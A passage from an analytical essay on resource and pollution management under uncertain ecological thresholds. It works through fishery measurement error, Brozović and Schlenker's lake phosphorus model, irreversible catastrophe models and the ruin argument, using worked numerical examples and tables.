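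Their explanation starts from a manager whose reading is just under 47.5. With perfect knowledge, the best quota is zero. If the reading may be wrong, the stock may be large enough to fish, so the best quota seems to be positive on average. But the manager should average the gains from leaving a fish, not the quotas, as an example on the same growth curve shows. Suppose the reading is 45 and the true stock is equally likely to be 30 or 60. One more fish left behind adds 1.4 fish next year if the stock is 30 and 0.8 if it is 60. The average, 1.1, is still above 1.05, so the fishery should stay closed.

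Another part of their account is more convincing. In their model the true stock equals the reading divided by the error, which makes the reading too low on average. With errors of up to 50%, a reading of 45 implies an average stock of about 49, enough to allow some fishing. Errors in future readings also affect the answer, but Sethi and colleagues could not work out the direction mathematically.

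Their manager uses only the latest reading. They made this choice to keep the model solvable and comparable with older ones, and they noted that a manager who used the whole record would do better. Memarzadeh and Boettiger (2018), in *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management*, solved this harder problem with an algorithm from robotics. In their model, the manager holds a belief about the current stock, updates it after every reading and harvest, and plans ahead from it.

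In one example, a fish stock has readings of 51, 54, 49 and 51 in four successive years. If the fifth reading is 75 and the manager wants to leave 50 fish, a rule based only on the latest reading gives a quota of 25. A manager who remembers the earlier years will suspect that 75 is too high and set a lower quota.

Memarzadeh and Boettiger simulated the same fishery 100 times under each of three policies, with growth noise of 15%. One policy kept escapement constant. Another fished at 80% of the rate that gives the largest sustainable catch, which resembles common practice in the United States. The third used the full record of readings. Without measurement error, the full-record policy and constant escapement did almost equally well. With an error of 15%, constant escapement earned less than the 80% rule, and many of its simulated stocks died out because runs of overly high readings led to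 very large harvests. The full-record policy kept the stock and the earnings close to what they would have been with perfect readings.

The same manager also lost almost nothing by assuming an error of 15% when the readings were exact. Since ignoring the error led to such large losses, a manager who is unsure how inaccurate the readings are should guess high.

They conclude that greater uncertainty leads to smaller harvests under most conditions. When the earlier record suggests a large stock and the latest reading is low, the manager should harvest at least as much as one who trusts the reading completely. When the record suggests a small stock, the manager should start fishing only at higher readings than that other manager would, and always take less. When the record and the reading agree, the best harvest is about the same as under perfect information, or slightly smaller.

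The simulations support this only within limits. The manager knows the growth curve exactly, and the largest error tested was 15%, whereas Memarzadeh and Boettiger cite an estimate that real stock assessments are off by about 36% on average. They also ran the policies on historical records of Argentine hake and European plaice, assuming an error of 10%. When the hake stock recovered slightly in 1995, constant escapement would have increased the catch immediately, and the full-record policy would have increased it by less. The comparison doesn't show how the fish would have responded.

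## What happens in the lake model when the threshold's location is unknown?

Brozović and Schlenker next replace the known threshold with a probability distribution that represents the manager's beliefs about its location, and they keep the yearly shocks. These beliefs stay the same every year, so the manager learns nothing from how the lake behaves.

### One loading for every possible threshold

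With a known threshold, the best total loading was the target stock minus both the average amount of phosphorus the lake will recycle and a precaution term. With an unknown threshold, the manager averages each term over all possible thresholds, weighting each threshold by how likely it seems, and subtracts those averages instead.

Suppose the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.14, the value Brozović and Schlenker use here, and the other parameters match the earlier lake, with a target stock of 0.683. The manager thinks the threshold is equally likely to be at 0.2 or 0.7. The best total loading would be 0.443 if the manager knew the threshold was at 0.2, and 0.495 if the manager knew it was at 0.7. Without knowing which is right, the manager does best with a total of 0.486.

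The manager can choose only one loading, so the manager averages the risk at that loading across the possible thresholds. Brozović and Schlenker instead describe their solution as a weighted average of the best loadings under certainty, which would be 0.469. At a total of 0.486, the lake would cross a threshold at 0.2 in 98% of years anyway, so the possibility of a threshold there gives the manager little reason to reduce the loading.

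Uncertainty about the threshold can lower precaution or raise it. In this example, the two candidate thresholds are 0.2 and 0.7, and precaution is 0.092. A manager who knew that the threshold was at their average, 0.45, would choose a precaution of 0.279, about three times as much. The same spread around 0.95 has the opposite effect. A manager who knows that the threshold is at 0.95 chooses a precaution of only 0.050, because ordinary shocks rarely carry the stock that far. If the manager instead thinks that 0.7 and 1.2 are equally likely, precaution rises to 0.130.

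Holding back does the most good when the threshold is at 0.45, so any spread around that point moves probability to thresholds where holding back does less good. A threshold at 0.95 is too far away to matter much, but a spread around it puts some probability on thresholds close enough to matter. Brozović and Schlenker make the same point with shocks of 0.2. The best total loading is lowest, at about 0.37, when the threshold is near 0.4, and almost equal to the target when the threshold is at 1.4. Becoming less sure of the threshold should therefore lead someone who was sure of 0.4 to add more phosphorus, and someone who was sure of 1.4 to add less.

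### Ignorance adds to the weather

If the belief is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the averages have an exact form. The lake tips when the shock is larger than the gap between the total loading and the threshold. The manager is unsure of both the shock and the gap, and the two uncertainties combine into one spread, S = √(σv² + σ²). Precaution is then

½·(φ(z)/S)·(Bkr + 2mr + r²), with z = (μ − c̄)/S.

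This is the formula for a known threshold, with S in place of the shock size σv and m in place of the threshold. Here m is the average threshold among the cases in which the lake only just tips. It equals (μσv² + c̄σ²)/S², so it moves from μ towards the total loading c̄ as uncertainty about the threshold grows.

Not knowing where the threshold is therefore affects the choice of loading in much the same way as larger weather shocks. Shocks of 0.14 together with a belief spread of 0.14 give the same chance of crossing as shocks of 0.20 with a known threshold. As in the one-shot model, the marginal risk eventually falls as uncertainty grows, but it now peaks when the combined spread S, rather than σ alone, equals the gap between the total loading and the average threshold.

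When the average threshold is distant, a wider belief also reduces the loss from crossing, which was fixed in the one-shot model. Harm grows with the square of the stock, so the recycled phosphorus does less damage if the lake tips at a low level, and m falls as the belief spreads below the average. If the average threshold is 0.2 above the target, the loss is 0.42 when the manager knows the threshold and 0.30 when σ is 0.4. As σ rises, precaution therefore peaks slightly before the marginal risk does.

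### A map of distance and uncertainty

Brozović and Schlenker draw the result as a contour map. The horizontal axis is the distance, which they call expected resilience: the average believed threshold minus the target stock, from −0.5 to 0.5. The vertical axis is the spread of the belief, σ, from 0.05 to 0.5. The contours mark levels of precaution, and shading separates the regions where a wider spread calls for more precaution from those where it calls for less. Solving the formula at points across the map gives these levels of precaution:

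| Spread σ | Distance −0.5 | Distance −0.2 | Distance 0 | Distance 0.2 | Distance 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.044 | 0.263 | 0.182 | 0.084 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 0.078 | 0.244 | 0.181 | 0.095 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.108 | 0.191 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.053 |
| 0.3 | 0.102 | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.110 | 0.071 |
| 0.4 | 0.092 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.102 | 0.076 |

At a distance of 0.4, the threshold is probably well out of reach, and precaution rises with the spread over almost the whole range shown on the map. At 0.2, it rises until the spread is about 0.25 and then falls. When the average threshold is at the target, precaution hardly changes at first and then declines. At −0.2, it falls from the start, because the manager already plans a loading very close to the average threshold.

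The amount of uncertainty needed to reverse the usual advice thus depends on the distance to the threshold. If the threshold is probably far off, the manager must be extremely unsure of its location before more uncertainty justifies less precaution, but if it is probably close, any increase in uncertainty does. Optimal precaution is still highest near the threshold. At every spread in the table, it is higher at a distance of −0.2 or 0 than at 0.4.

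When the distance is negative, the average threshold is below the target, so a manager who ignored the threshold would usually have a murky lake. Precaution then means cutting the loading to give the lake a chance of being clear. At a distance of −0.5 and a spread of 0.05, the threshold is almost certainly so low that the lake is murky in 96% of years under the best policy. Cutting further would achieve little, so precaution is only 0.044. At the same distance but a spread of 0.2, the threshold may well be higher, and holding the stock 0.108 below the target gives a clear lake in 18% of years. Precaution falls again at larger spreads.

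This reason for caution on the murky side depends on how easily the lake recovers. In the book chapter *Can We Predict Thresholds Without Crossing Them?*, the ecologist Stephen Carpenter describes a lake whose sediment stores phosphorus, so the water clears only after several years of low inflow. He reports that an earlier study of such lakes, by Ludwig, Carpenter and Brock (2003), found that the best policy for an already murky lake can be to give up on it and use it as a dump. That conclusion was very sensitive to how heavily the manager discounts the future, since the cost of restoring the lake comes years before the benefit.

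Carpenter (2002), in *Ecological Futures*, modelled the same problem in a fishery, where the fish population collapses if it drops below a threshold. The best policy is to maintain a healthy stock above the threshold, but to catch the remaining fish as fast as possible below it, because they will disappear anyway. In Brozović and Schlenker's lake, by contrast, one year of low phosphorus is enough to end the damage, so trying for a clear lake is worthwhile even when success is unlikely.

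### What the propositions prove

Three propositions cover the unknown threshold, and they prove less than the map suggests.

Proposition 8 states that a wider belief increases precaution if and only if it lowers the best total loading. The proof accounts for how the expected stock changes with the loading but omits a direct effect. Even if the loading stays the same, a wider belief changes the manager's estimate of the chance that the lake will tip. When this effect is included, loading and precaution can fall together. At a distance of 0.2, raising the spread from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the best total loading from 0.542 to 0.539. But the estimated chance of crossing the threshold rises from 15% to 21%, so the manager expects more recycled phosphorus. The expected stock therefore rises from 0.572 to 0.581, which means precaution falls.

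Whether greater uncertainty justifies less care can depend on how care is measured. At this distance, care peaks at a spread of about 0.25 when measured by the expected stock, and at about 0.41 when measured by how much farms and factories may add. Between these two spreads, a manager who becomes less certain should tighten the limits slightly but still expect a dirtier lake.

Proposition 9 states that precaution can rise and then fall as the belief about the threshold spreads. The proof assumes a normal belief. Widening it moves probability from thresholds within one standard deviation of the average to those further out. If the planned loading is more than one standard deviation below the average threshold and the shocks are small, the thresholds that the lake might actually cross are among those that gain probability. The best loading therefore falls, which establishes the rise in precaution.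 For the later fall in precaution, Brozović and Schlenker rely on the map and report that other parameter values gave similar results.

By Proposition 10, the best loading stops responding to the spread as the spread grows without limit, but this does not determine whether precaution ends up high or low. Under a normal belief, the exact formula implies that precaution shrinks to zero, because the marginal risk φ(z)/S shrinks to zero as the spread S grows while the loss from crossing stays bounded. Since precaution is above zero at every moderate spread, it has to fall eventually. The reversal is therefore a general feature of this lake under normal beliefs, although the spread at which it happens depends on the parameter values.

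### Two camps that disagree about research

Brozović and Schlenker use the map to interpret disputes over climate policy. Pessimists want immediate cuts in emissions until scientists understand the climate better, while optimists want no costly cuts until then. In the published version, Brozović and Schlenker apply the argument to regulators in general.

In one example, pessimists and optimists agree on the economics, on how the system works and on a distance of 0.2. They differ only in how sure they are of the threshold's location, with a spread of 0.4 for the pessimists and 0.1 for the optimists. Reducing uncertainty would then call for more precaution from the pessimists and less from the optimists.

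The formula confirms this for modest reductions. Narrowing the pessimists' spread from 0.4 to 0.25 raises their precaution from 0.102 to 0.112, while narrowing the optimists' spread from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers theirs from 0.095 to 0.084. But if research located the threshold exactly, still 0.2 above the target, both camps' precaution would fall to 0.079, so the pessimists would become more careful during the research and then less careful by the end.

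Before any research is done, the two camps should also behave almost identically, since precautions of 0.102 and 0.095 both mean holding the expected stock about 14 or 15% below the target. The example doesn't support the optimists' view that costly cuts should wait, because Brozović and Schlenker conclude that merely suspecting a threshold justifies some precaution. It can explain why two groups react differently to the same new evidence, but not why only one of them wants to act now.

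The best total loading can rise even as the expected risk of tipping falls. When the pessimists' spread narrows from 0.4 to 0.25, their best total loading rises slightly, from 0.539 to 0.546. They now expect the lake to tip in 12% of years instead of 21%. They therefore expect a cleaner lake, which leaves room for a little more pollution. Research would justify a tighter limit only if they began with a wider spread. For example, narrowing it from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers the best total from 0.548 to 0.539.

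### Why earlier lake studies reached other conclusions

Earlier computer studies of lakes had mostly found that uncertainty calls for more care. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, calculated the phosphorus inflow that gives the greatest long-run net benefit. They compared a fully predictable lake with lakes subject to random weather, policy delays or uncertain parameters. The best inflow was usually higher for the predictable lake, so they recommended setting targets below those from traditional models without randomness.

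That comparison cannot reveal the reversal. If the threshold is known, lies above the target, and no shocks occur, the manager needs no precaution, so any uncertainty that makes crossing possible, however slight or large, will raise precaution above zero. The fall appears only when a moderately uncertain manager is compared with a very uncertain one. Brozović and Schlenker made this comparison using the published results and found the rise and fall in two studies, this one and the 2003 study by Ludwig, Carpenter and Brock. The practical advice from 1999 still holds, because a manager who ignores uncertainty altogether will usually pollute too much.

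A third study, by Peterson, Carpenter and Brock (2003), described what it called an apparently rational route to collapse. Its manager chooses between two models of the lake, as Bond and Loomis (2008) explain in *Using Numerical Dynamic Programming to Compare Passive and Active Learning*. In one model the lake never recycles phosphorus, and in the other it always does, so neither contains a threshold. After each year, the manager gives more weight to the model that fitted better.

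Brozović and Schlenker's formula includes both models as special cases, one with an infinitely high threshold and the other with an infinitely low one, and it can reproduce the trap. The best total loading is 0.683 if the lake never recycles and 0.483 if it always does. Suppose the real threshold is 0.6. While the water is clear, the evidence favours the model without recycling, so the manager moves towards 0.683, where the lake would cross the threshold in about 72% of years. Once the water turns murky, the evidence favours the model with constant recycling, so the manager retreats towards 0.483. The lake then usually clears, and the cycle starts again.

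A manager who knew about the threshold at 0.6 would choose 0.436, which is lower than the optimum under either model, and the lake would cross the threshold in about 12% of years. Averaging the two models can never lead to this choice, because neither gives a reason to stay below a threshold.

Ecologists and economists drew different lessons from the collapse. In *Uncertainty in Ecological Inference and Forecasting*, which introduced the study in the journal *Ecology*, Clark (2003) wrote that even "correct" models are not enough to ensure wise decisions when a system is inherently unpredictable. Brozović and Schlenker blame the manager's set of models, because it left out the possibility of a threshold. Their explanation is better for this lake, because including that possibility removes the cause of the cycle. But the quality of a manager's decisions then depends on which possibilities are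 included, and real managers cannot be sure they have included them all.

Carpenter found a similar weakness in a fishery model. He fitted two versions to simulated data from 25 lakes over two years, one that included fish habitat quality and one that did not. Data covering only a narrow range of conditions could not distinguish the two, and both led to overfishing near the threshold. Weighting them by their probabilities still made the harvest too large there. Here too, uncertainty made managers less careful, but this was an error that better data would have corrected.

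### Later work on the result

Bond and Loomis gave the manager a belief about the threshold itself, using almost the same numbers as Brozović and Schlenker. The threshold was at either 0.2 or 0.7, and the manager did not plan ahead for learning which. For phosphorus levels between these two values, the best loading was lower when the manager put 50 or 75% probability on the low threshold than if the manager had known the threshold was at either value. At 25%, the best loading was the same as if the threshold were known to be at 0.7. Bond and Loomis interpreted the lower loadings as an instance of the precautionary principle.

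Moving from certainty that the threshold is at 0.7 to an even chance of 0.2 or 0.7 lowers the average from 0.7 to 0.45. The belief becomes both wider and more pessimistic, so this result can't separate the two effects and isn't evidence against the reversal. The timing in their lake model also differs, because this year's stock, not this year's loading, determines whether the lake recycles phosphorus next year.

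The lake result conflicts more directly with work on groundwater by Tsur and Zemel (2004), who found that greater uncertainty always makes the manager more careful if pollution is not subject to outside shocks and only the threshold's location is uncertain. Brozović and Schlenker reply that more uncertainty means a higher hazard in the groundwater model, but can make crossing the threshold either more or less likely in the lake model. Managers in the groundwater work also never want to cross the threshold, whereas the lake's manager regularly crosses it and accepts the damage.

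Later economists have generally treated the result as one of several possibilities. Diekert writes that threshold uncertainty may lead either to a safe minimum standard of conservation or to less precaution, depending on how the cost of control compares with the reduction in risk. *Managing ecological systems with unknown threshold locations* (Rogers 2013) extends the approach to managers who narrow their beliefs about the threshold as they go. It finds that these managers should generally accept more risk of crossing it than managers who ignore the value of information.

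## Does the result hold when crossing the threshold cannot be undone?

In the lake model, a single clean year can end the damage. In the one-shot model, the manager suffers a fixed loss but keeps the gains from the stock. Crossing an irreversible threshold can end those gains too. Brozović and Schlenker suggest that learning more about an irreversible threshold can also raise or lower precaution, but they prove this only for reversible ones. A second simple model, in which crossing the threshold destroys everything, shows when their suggestion holds.

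### When crossing destroys everything

The manager again chooses a stock x once. Each unit yields benefits worth 1, counted over all future years. The manager also has something worth A that does not depend on the stock, such as the lake's fish and drinking water. This is the stake. If the stock reaches the threshold, the manager permanently loses both the benefits and the stake, so the manager maximises

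(A + x) × the chance of survival.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between μ − w and μ + w. The lake is certainly safe at a stock of zero, so w cannot exceed μ. Any stock below μ − w is also safe, so the manager chooses a stock of at least μ − w. At a stock x above μ − w, the lake survives with probability (μ + w − x)/(2w). One more unit brings in 1 if the lake survives, but it raises the chance of losing A + x by 1/(2w). The expected gain and loss are equal when μ + w − x = A + x, which gives x = (μ + w − A)/2. The best stock is the larger of μ − w and (μ + w − A)/2.

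The manager should keep raising the stock as long as the distance to the top of the range is greater than the total value at risk. When the range is narrow, the manager stops at the bottom of it, which drops by one unit whenever w grows by one. When the range is wide, the manager accepts some risk, and the best stock rises by half a unit whenever w grows by one. Caution, measured as the margin below the average threshold, therefore peaks at w = (μ + A)/3. The table uses an average threshold of 100.

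| w | Best stock if A = 0 | Chance of crossing if A = 0 | Expected value if A = 0 | Best stock if A = 50 | Best stock if A = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0% | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 33.3 | 66.7 | 0% | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 50 | 75 | 25% | 56.3 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 33% | 53.3 | 55 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 75 | 0 |

With no stake, the manager becomes more careful until w reaches 33.3 and less careful after that. At w = 100, the manager goes to the average threshold and accepts an even chance of losing everything. Irreversibility alone therefore does not remove the reversal. The expected value still falls all the way down the column.

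With a stake of 50, caution starts to fall only when the spread reaches w = 50. With a stake of 200 or more, it would start to fall only at a spread of at least 100. The widest possible belief has a spread of 100, so caution rises over the whole range. In general, the reversal disappears when the stake A is at least 2μ, which is twice the gains from raising the stock to the average threshold.

Under a wide belief the margin is (μ + A − w)/2, so the average threshold μ and the stake A affect it only through their sum. A stake of 50 increases the margin by as much as moving the average threshold 50 units further away. Brozović and Schlenker's map showed that a distant threshold delays the reversal, and a large stake does the same in this model.

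The reversal also occurs when the belief about the threshold is normal rather than flat. With an average threshold of 100 and no stake, the best stock falls to about 77 when the standard deviation σ is about 27, then rises to near 80 when σ is 40. The turning point is again proportional to the average threshold μ plus the stake A, at a σ of about 0.27 × (μ + A).

Permanence matters because it makes the loss larger. In the first one-shot model, the margin was widest at a spread proportional to the loss from crossing, and any further uncertainty narrowed it. At a discount rate of 4%, damage of 1 unit a year is worth about 8 units today if it lasts ten years and 25 if it never ends. Making a ten-year loss permanent therefore roughly triples the spread at which the margin starts to narrow. Permanent damage is an infinite loss only if the manager does not discount the future, and in that case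 the margin keeps widening as uncertainty grows.

### Catastrophes that can strike in any year

Most research on irreversible catastrophes uses "more uncertainty" in a different sense. Cropper (1976), in *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, studied events that cut a society's consumption to zero. The loss can be temporary, as with radioactive pollution from a power plant, or permanent, as when a society unexpectedly exhausts a resource that has no substitute. She described the permanent case as "tantamount to truncating the planning horizon". The risk of such a loss gives a society a reason to consume more now, which works against caution.

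Clarke and Reed (1994), in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, assumed that more pollution never makes the catastrophe less likely. According to Brozović and Schlenker, Clarke and Reed found that an exogenous increase in the risk of catastrophe can make the optimal policy either more or less cautious. Such an increase does not imply greater uncertainty about where a threshold lies.

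Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, use a fishery to separate the two effects behind this ambiguity. Let G(s) be the yearly growth of a fish stock s, and r the discount rate. Without any threat, the best stock is where one more fish in the sea adds growth at the rate r, so G′(s) = r. If the stock can suddenly collapse to zero with a hazard of λ(s) a year, the condition becomes

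G′(s) = r + λ(s) + λ′(s)·G(s)/(r + λ(s)).

The added λ(s) works like a higher discount rate. Fish left in the sea may vanish before anyone catches them, so the manager should catch more now. But the last term is negative because a larger stock makes collapse less likely, which is a reason to leave more fish.

Which effect is stronger depends on how much the manager can influence the hazard. With the growth curve and discount rate of the earlier fishery example, the best stock without a threat is again 47.5. A hazard of 10% a year that the manager cannot change lowers it to 42.5. If the annual hazard falls from 12% in an empty sea to 10% in a full one, following 10% + 2% × (1 − s/100)², the best stock is 44. If it falls from 20% to zero, following 20% × (1 − s/100)², the best stock is 67.

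Polasky and colleagues then consider a permanent change that makes the fish grow more slowly but kills none of them. If the manager cannot affect how likely the change is, the threat has no effect on the best stock, because any fish left in the sea can still be sold after the change. If a larger stock makes the change less likely, the manager always leaves more fish than without the threat. So a permanent change can lead to less caution, more caution or no difference, depending on what it destroys and whether restraint makes it less likely.

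These results assume that the price of fish stays the same however many the manager catches. In *The optimal management of renewable resources under the risk of potential regime shift*, Ren and Polasky (2014) derive a condition under which the threat makes the best policy more aggressive instead of more careful. In their simulations, aggressive management can be best at reasonable parameter values, so the result for slower growth does not always hold.

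In the fishery model, collapse destroys only the value of future catches, which amounts to a stake of zero. Suppose a living fish stock also provides benefits worth a each year, such as tourism, which end with the collapse. With the price of a fish set to 1, a is then added to G(s) in the last term of the condition. In the example where the hazard runs from 12% to 10%, a must be a little over twice the value of the yearly catch before the threat makes the manager leave more than 47.5. If the hazard is constant, no stake is large enough to have this effect, because the manager can do nothing to protect it.

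### Why a worse catastrophe can justify more pollution

The same comparison gives a stranger result for pollution. *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, by de Zeeuw and Zemel, models damage that grows with the square of the pollution stock. At a random time, the damage from any given stock jumps permanently. Suppose emissions of E give a yearly benefit of 10E − E²/2, and a stock of P causes yearly damage of 0.01 × P²/2. If 10% of the pollution decays each year and the discount rate is 5%, the best long-run stock without the threat of a jump is 60.

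A 5% chance each year that the damage triples lowers the best long-run pollution stock to 52.7, while a 5% chance each year of a "doomsday event" that ends all economic activity raises it to 66.7. The worse event justifies more pollution, even though both are permanent and equally likely.

The two kinds of event give different results because the loss depends differently on the pollution stock when the event strikes. If the event triples the damage from pollution, the loss is larger when the stock is higher, so keeping the stock low limits it. In a doomsday event, the loss is the value of continuing, which is smaller if the environment is already badly polluted. Tsur and Zemel had given a similar explanation for the ambiguity in models of irreversible catastrophe, where more pollution raises the hazard but reduces the amount left to lose.

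In the total-loss model, by contrast, each extra unit of stock adds to what the manager would lose. Caution falls in that model only because restraint removes so little risk when the range of possible thresholds is wide.

When more pollution also raises the hazard, the threat of tripled damage can lead the manager to keep the stock lower than would be best once damage had tripled. In the example, the best long-run stock after the tripling is 33.3. Suppose that the hazard is 5% a year at that stock and that each further unit of pollution adds more than 0.6 percentage points to it. The manager should then keep the stock below 33.3 before damage triples, to make the tripling less likely. For a doomsday event, whether a rising hazard leads to more or less pollution depends on how steeply it rises. For this reason, de Zeeuw and Zemel warn against careless use of doomsday models in setting policy.

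### Not knowing how low the water can go

Tsur and Zemel (2002), in *Endangered aquifers*, the first version of their groundwater study, treat ignorance of the threshold as a separate problem. Their aquifer lies near the coast, and sea water may rush in if the fresh water falls to some critical level. They call this event endogenous if it depends only on pumping, although the manager doesn't know the critical level, and exogenous if chance events outside the manager's control can also trigger it. They classify Cropper's catastrophe as exogenous, whereas Polasky and colleagues describe it as crossing a threshold whose location is unknown.

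If the manager knows the critical level, the best policy is never to reach it. The damage then never happens, so its size and whether it can be undone matter only when the manager is uncertain about the level.

Under endogenous uncertainty, the manager can avoid all risk by not letting the water fall below its lowest level so far, so the water can settle anywhere in a range of levels rather than at just one. The bottom of the range is the level that would be best without any threat, and if the water is lower than that, the manager lets it rise to that level. If the water is above the range, the manager pumps it down to the top, where the gain from drawing out one more unit no longer exceeds the expected loss. Within the range, the manager keeps the water where it is. The manager therefore never pumps more than a manager who faces no threat, and often pumps less.

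Under exogenous uncertainty, no water level is completely safe, and the range of resting points shrinks to one. If the event is irreversible and its hazard is the same at every water level, the manager pumps more than without the threat, to collect as much benefit as possible before the event. If the event instead has a fixed cleaning cost, the same constant hazard doesn't change how much the manager pumps.

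Irreversible damage does not always justify the most caution in this model either, because the size of the loss matters more than whether it can be undone. After an irreversible event, the manager loses the future value of the aquifer. In a full aquifer this value is zero, because no new water flows in to replace what the manager takes out, so some pumping is always worthwhile. But a curable event can have a cleaning cost so high that the manager should never lower the water level.

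Tsur and Zemel's aquifer study, the main evidence for the claim that not knowing a threshold's location always makes a manager more careful, compares a manager who faces an unknown threshold with one who faces none. It does not compare wide and narrow beliefs about the threshold's location. When those are compared using the study's own formula, the wider belief can lead to less precaution.

In that formula, the top of the range depends on the hazard, which is the probability density at the current water level divided by the probability that the critical level is at or below it. If the critical level is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60 and the water is at 55, the hazard of lowering it by one more unit is about 1 in 15, or 6.7%. If the belief widens to between 20 and 80, the hazard drops to 1 in 35, or 2.9%, which justifies more pumping. At a water level of 70, the hazard is zero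 for a belief of 40 to 60, 2% for 20 to 80 and 1.4% for 0 to 100, so caution first rises and then falls as the belief widens. Whether this pattern holds when a manager learns from each safe step is a separate question.

In a later survey, *Resource Management Under Catastrophic Threats*, Tsur and Zemel (2021) classify models of catastrophe by what triggers the event, what happens afterwards and what form the damage takes. They conclude that each strongly affects the best response.

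### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that when an action could cause ruin, more uncertainty always calls for more precaution. Ruin here means a loss from which no recovery is possible. They limit the principle to harm that could spread through a whole system, such as the extinction of humanity. They apply it to genetically modified crops but not to small amounts of nuclear power, because they think the harm from a nuclear accident would stay local.

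Their argument has three steps. First, small risks of ruin add up. Someone who takes a one in 10,000 risk 10,000 times has a 63% chance of ruin, and with enough repetitions ruin is nearly certain. Second, ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it. Third, greater uncertainty widens the distribution of possible outcomes and so makes ruin more likely. They conclude that people who distrust climate models should want stricter climate policy, since doubt about the models makes the worst outcomes more likely.

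The third step is correct for any stock below the average threshold. Suppose the belief is normal with an average of 100 and the stock is 50. The chance that the threshold has already been crossed is 0.6% if σ is 20, 16% if σ is 50 and 31% if σ is 100. This settles some decisions in their favour. In the total-loss model with a stake of 200, suppose the only choice is whether to raise the stock from zero to 80. Refusing is worth 200. Accepting is worth 280 if the belief is "80 to 120", because no possible threshold is below 80. Under "40 to 160" the chance of survival is two-thirds, so accepting is worth only 187, and under "0 to 200" it is worth 168. Refusing is therefore better under both of the wider beliefs.

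If the manager can choose any level, however, the best choice depends on the marginal risk. At a stock of 50, it is 0.09 percentage points per unit if σ is 20, 0.48 points if σ is 50, and 0.35 points if σ is 100. When σ rises from 50 to 100, the danger nearly doubles, but giving up a unit of stock reduces it by less. Taleb and colleagues are right that the danger rises, but they go too far when they conclude that this must always lead to more restraint. Their conclusion also holds for this choice if the threshold is far away compared with the spread of beliefs, because then both the danger and the benefit of restraint grow with uncertainty.

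The first step applies to random shocks, not to a fixed threshold in an unknown place. Shocks recur every year, so the risk of staying near the threshold builds up over time. But if the threshold is fixed and crossing it has an immediate effect, a stock of 80 that was safe last year is also safe this year. This is why Tsur and Zemel's range of resting points exists.

The second step also has a problem, because if the harm of ruin is literally infinite, a one-in-a-billion chance of it and an even chance have the same infinite expected harm. Any chance of ruin then justifies the most caution possible, so doubt can never justify more. Taleb and colleagues do not apply their rule this strictly. They regard some risks as practically zero, and they are not worried when uncertainty about a mild kind of variation raises the chance of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰. Ignoring such small chances amounts to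 treating the harm of ruin as very large but finite, which makes a trade-off possible again.

A very large finite stake can still make caution rise with uncertainty over the range of beliefs people are likely to hold. In the total-loss model with a normal belief, an average threshold of 100 and a stake of 1,000, caution rises until the standard deviation σ reaches about 295. Someone whose best guess is 100 is unlikely to be that unsure.

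The best part of their case is that large stakes also make unlikely possibilities important. Under the earlier belief, with 90% weight on "90 to 110" and 10% on "0 to 200", a manager facing a stake of 200 still stops just under 90. With a stake of 2,000, the first unit of stock adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of losing everything, an expected loss of 1, which cancels its benefit. Each further unit brings less benefit than expected loss, so the manager should not raise the stock at all. A manager sure of "90 to 110" would still raise it to just under 90.

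The argument also assumes that the manager has a safe alternative. If refusing an action also carries some chance of ruin, both options have infinite expected loss, so expected loss cannot rank them and the manager has to compare the chances of ruin. If the aim is to keep the chance of ruin low, more doubt about the action favours refusing it only if that doubt raises the chance of ruin from acting more than the chance of ruin from refusing.

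## Does learning by surviving restore the case for caution?

A manager who raises the stock in steps can check the lake after each one. If a lake tips as soon as its stock reaches the threshold, a lake that is still clear at a stock of 50 must have a threshold above 50. The manager can then rule out thresholds of 50 or less and spread the probability over the higher ones.

Suppose one manager thinks every threshold from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and another thinks the same of every threshold from 0 to 200. The table gives the hazard of the next unit and the average threshold each manager expects after safely raising the stock to various levels.

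| Stock reached safely | Hazard, "0 to 100" | Expected threshold | Hazard, "0 to 200" | Expected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50 | 0.5% | 100 |
| 50 | 2% | 75 | 0.67% | 125 |
| 80 | 5% | 90 | 0.83% | 140 |
| 95 | 20% | 97.5 | 0.95% | 147.5 |

Each safe unit raises the expected threshold by half a unit but raises the stock by a whole unit, so the expected gap between them shrinks and the next step becomes more dangerous. For the second manager the danger grows slowly, because at a stock of 95 the threshold could still lie anywhere in the next 105 units.

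The second belief is also more optimistic, since its average is 100 instead of 50. When two beliefs have the same average, the wider one makes some steps look safer and others riskier. At a stock of 90, the hazard is 1.7% under "50 to 150" and 0.9% under "0 to 200", but at a stock of 40 it is zero under the first belief and 0.6% under the second.

Survival can also make the next step much safer if the stock has just passed a level the manager strongly suspected. Under the earlier belief with 90% weight on "90 to 110" and 10% on "0 to 200", the hazard is about 50% at a stock of 109 and only 1.1% at 110.

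### A manager who can stop on the way

In the one-shot model, a very uncertain manager went straight to the cap of 130 because each unit added so little risk. Suppose the manager can now pause at any point and see at once whether the lake has tipped. Each unit is still worth 1 and tipping still costs 100. After tipping there is nothing left to protect, so the manager goes to the cap and ends up with 130 − 100 = 30.

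At a safe stock of x, one more unit brings a gain of 1 and a small chance of dropping from x to 30. If the manager believes the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range whose top is H, the manager stops when H − x = x − 30, or at the bottom of the range if that is higher.

| Belief | Best stock, one choice | Best stock, able to look | Payoff, one choice | Payoff, able to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
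| 90 to 110 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 60 to 140 | 60 | 85 | 60 | 67.8 |
| 40 to 160 | 130 | 95 | 55 | 65.2 |
| 0 to 200 | 130 | 115 | 65 | 66.1 |

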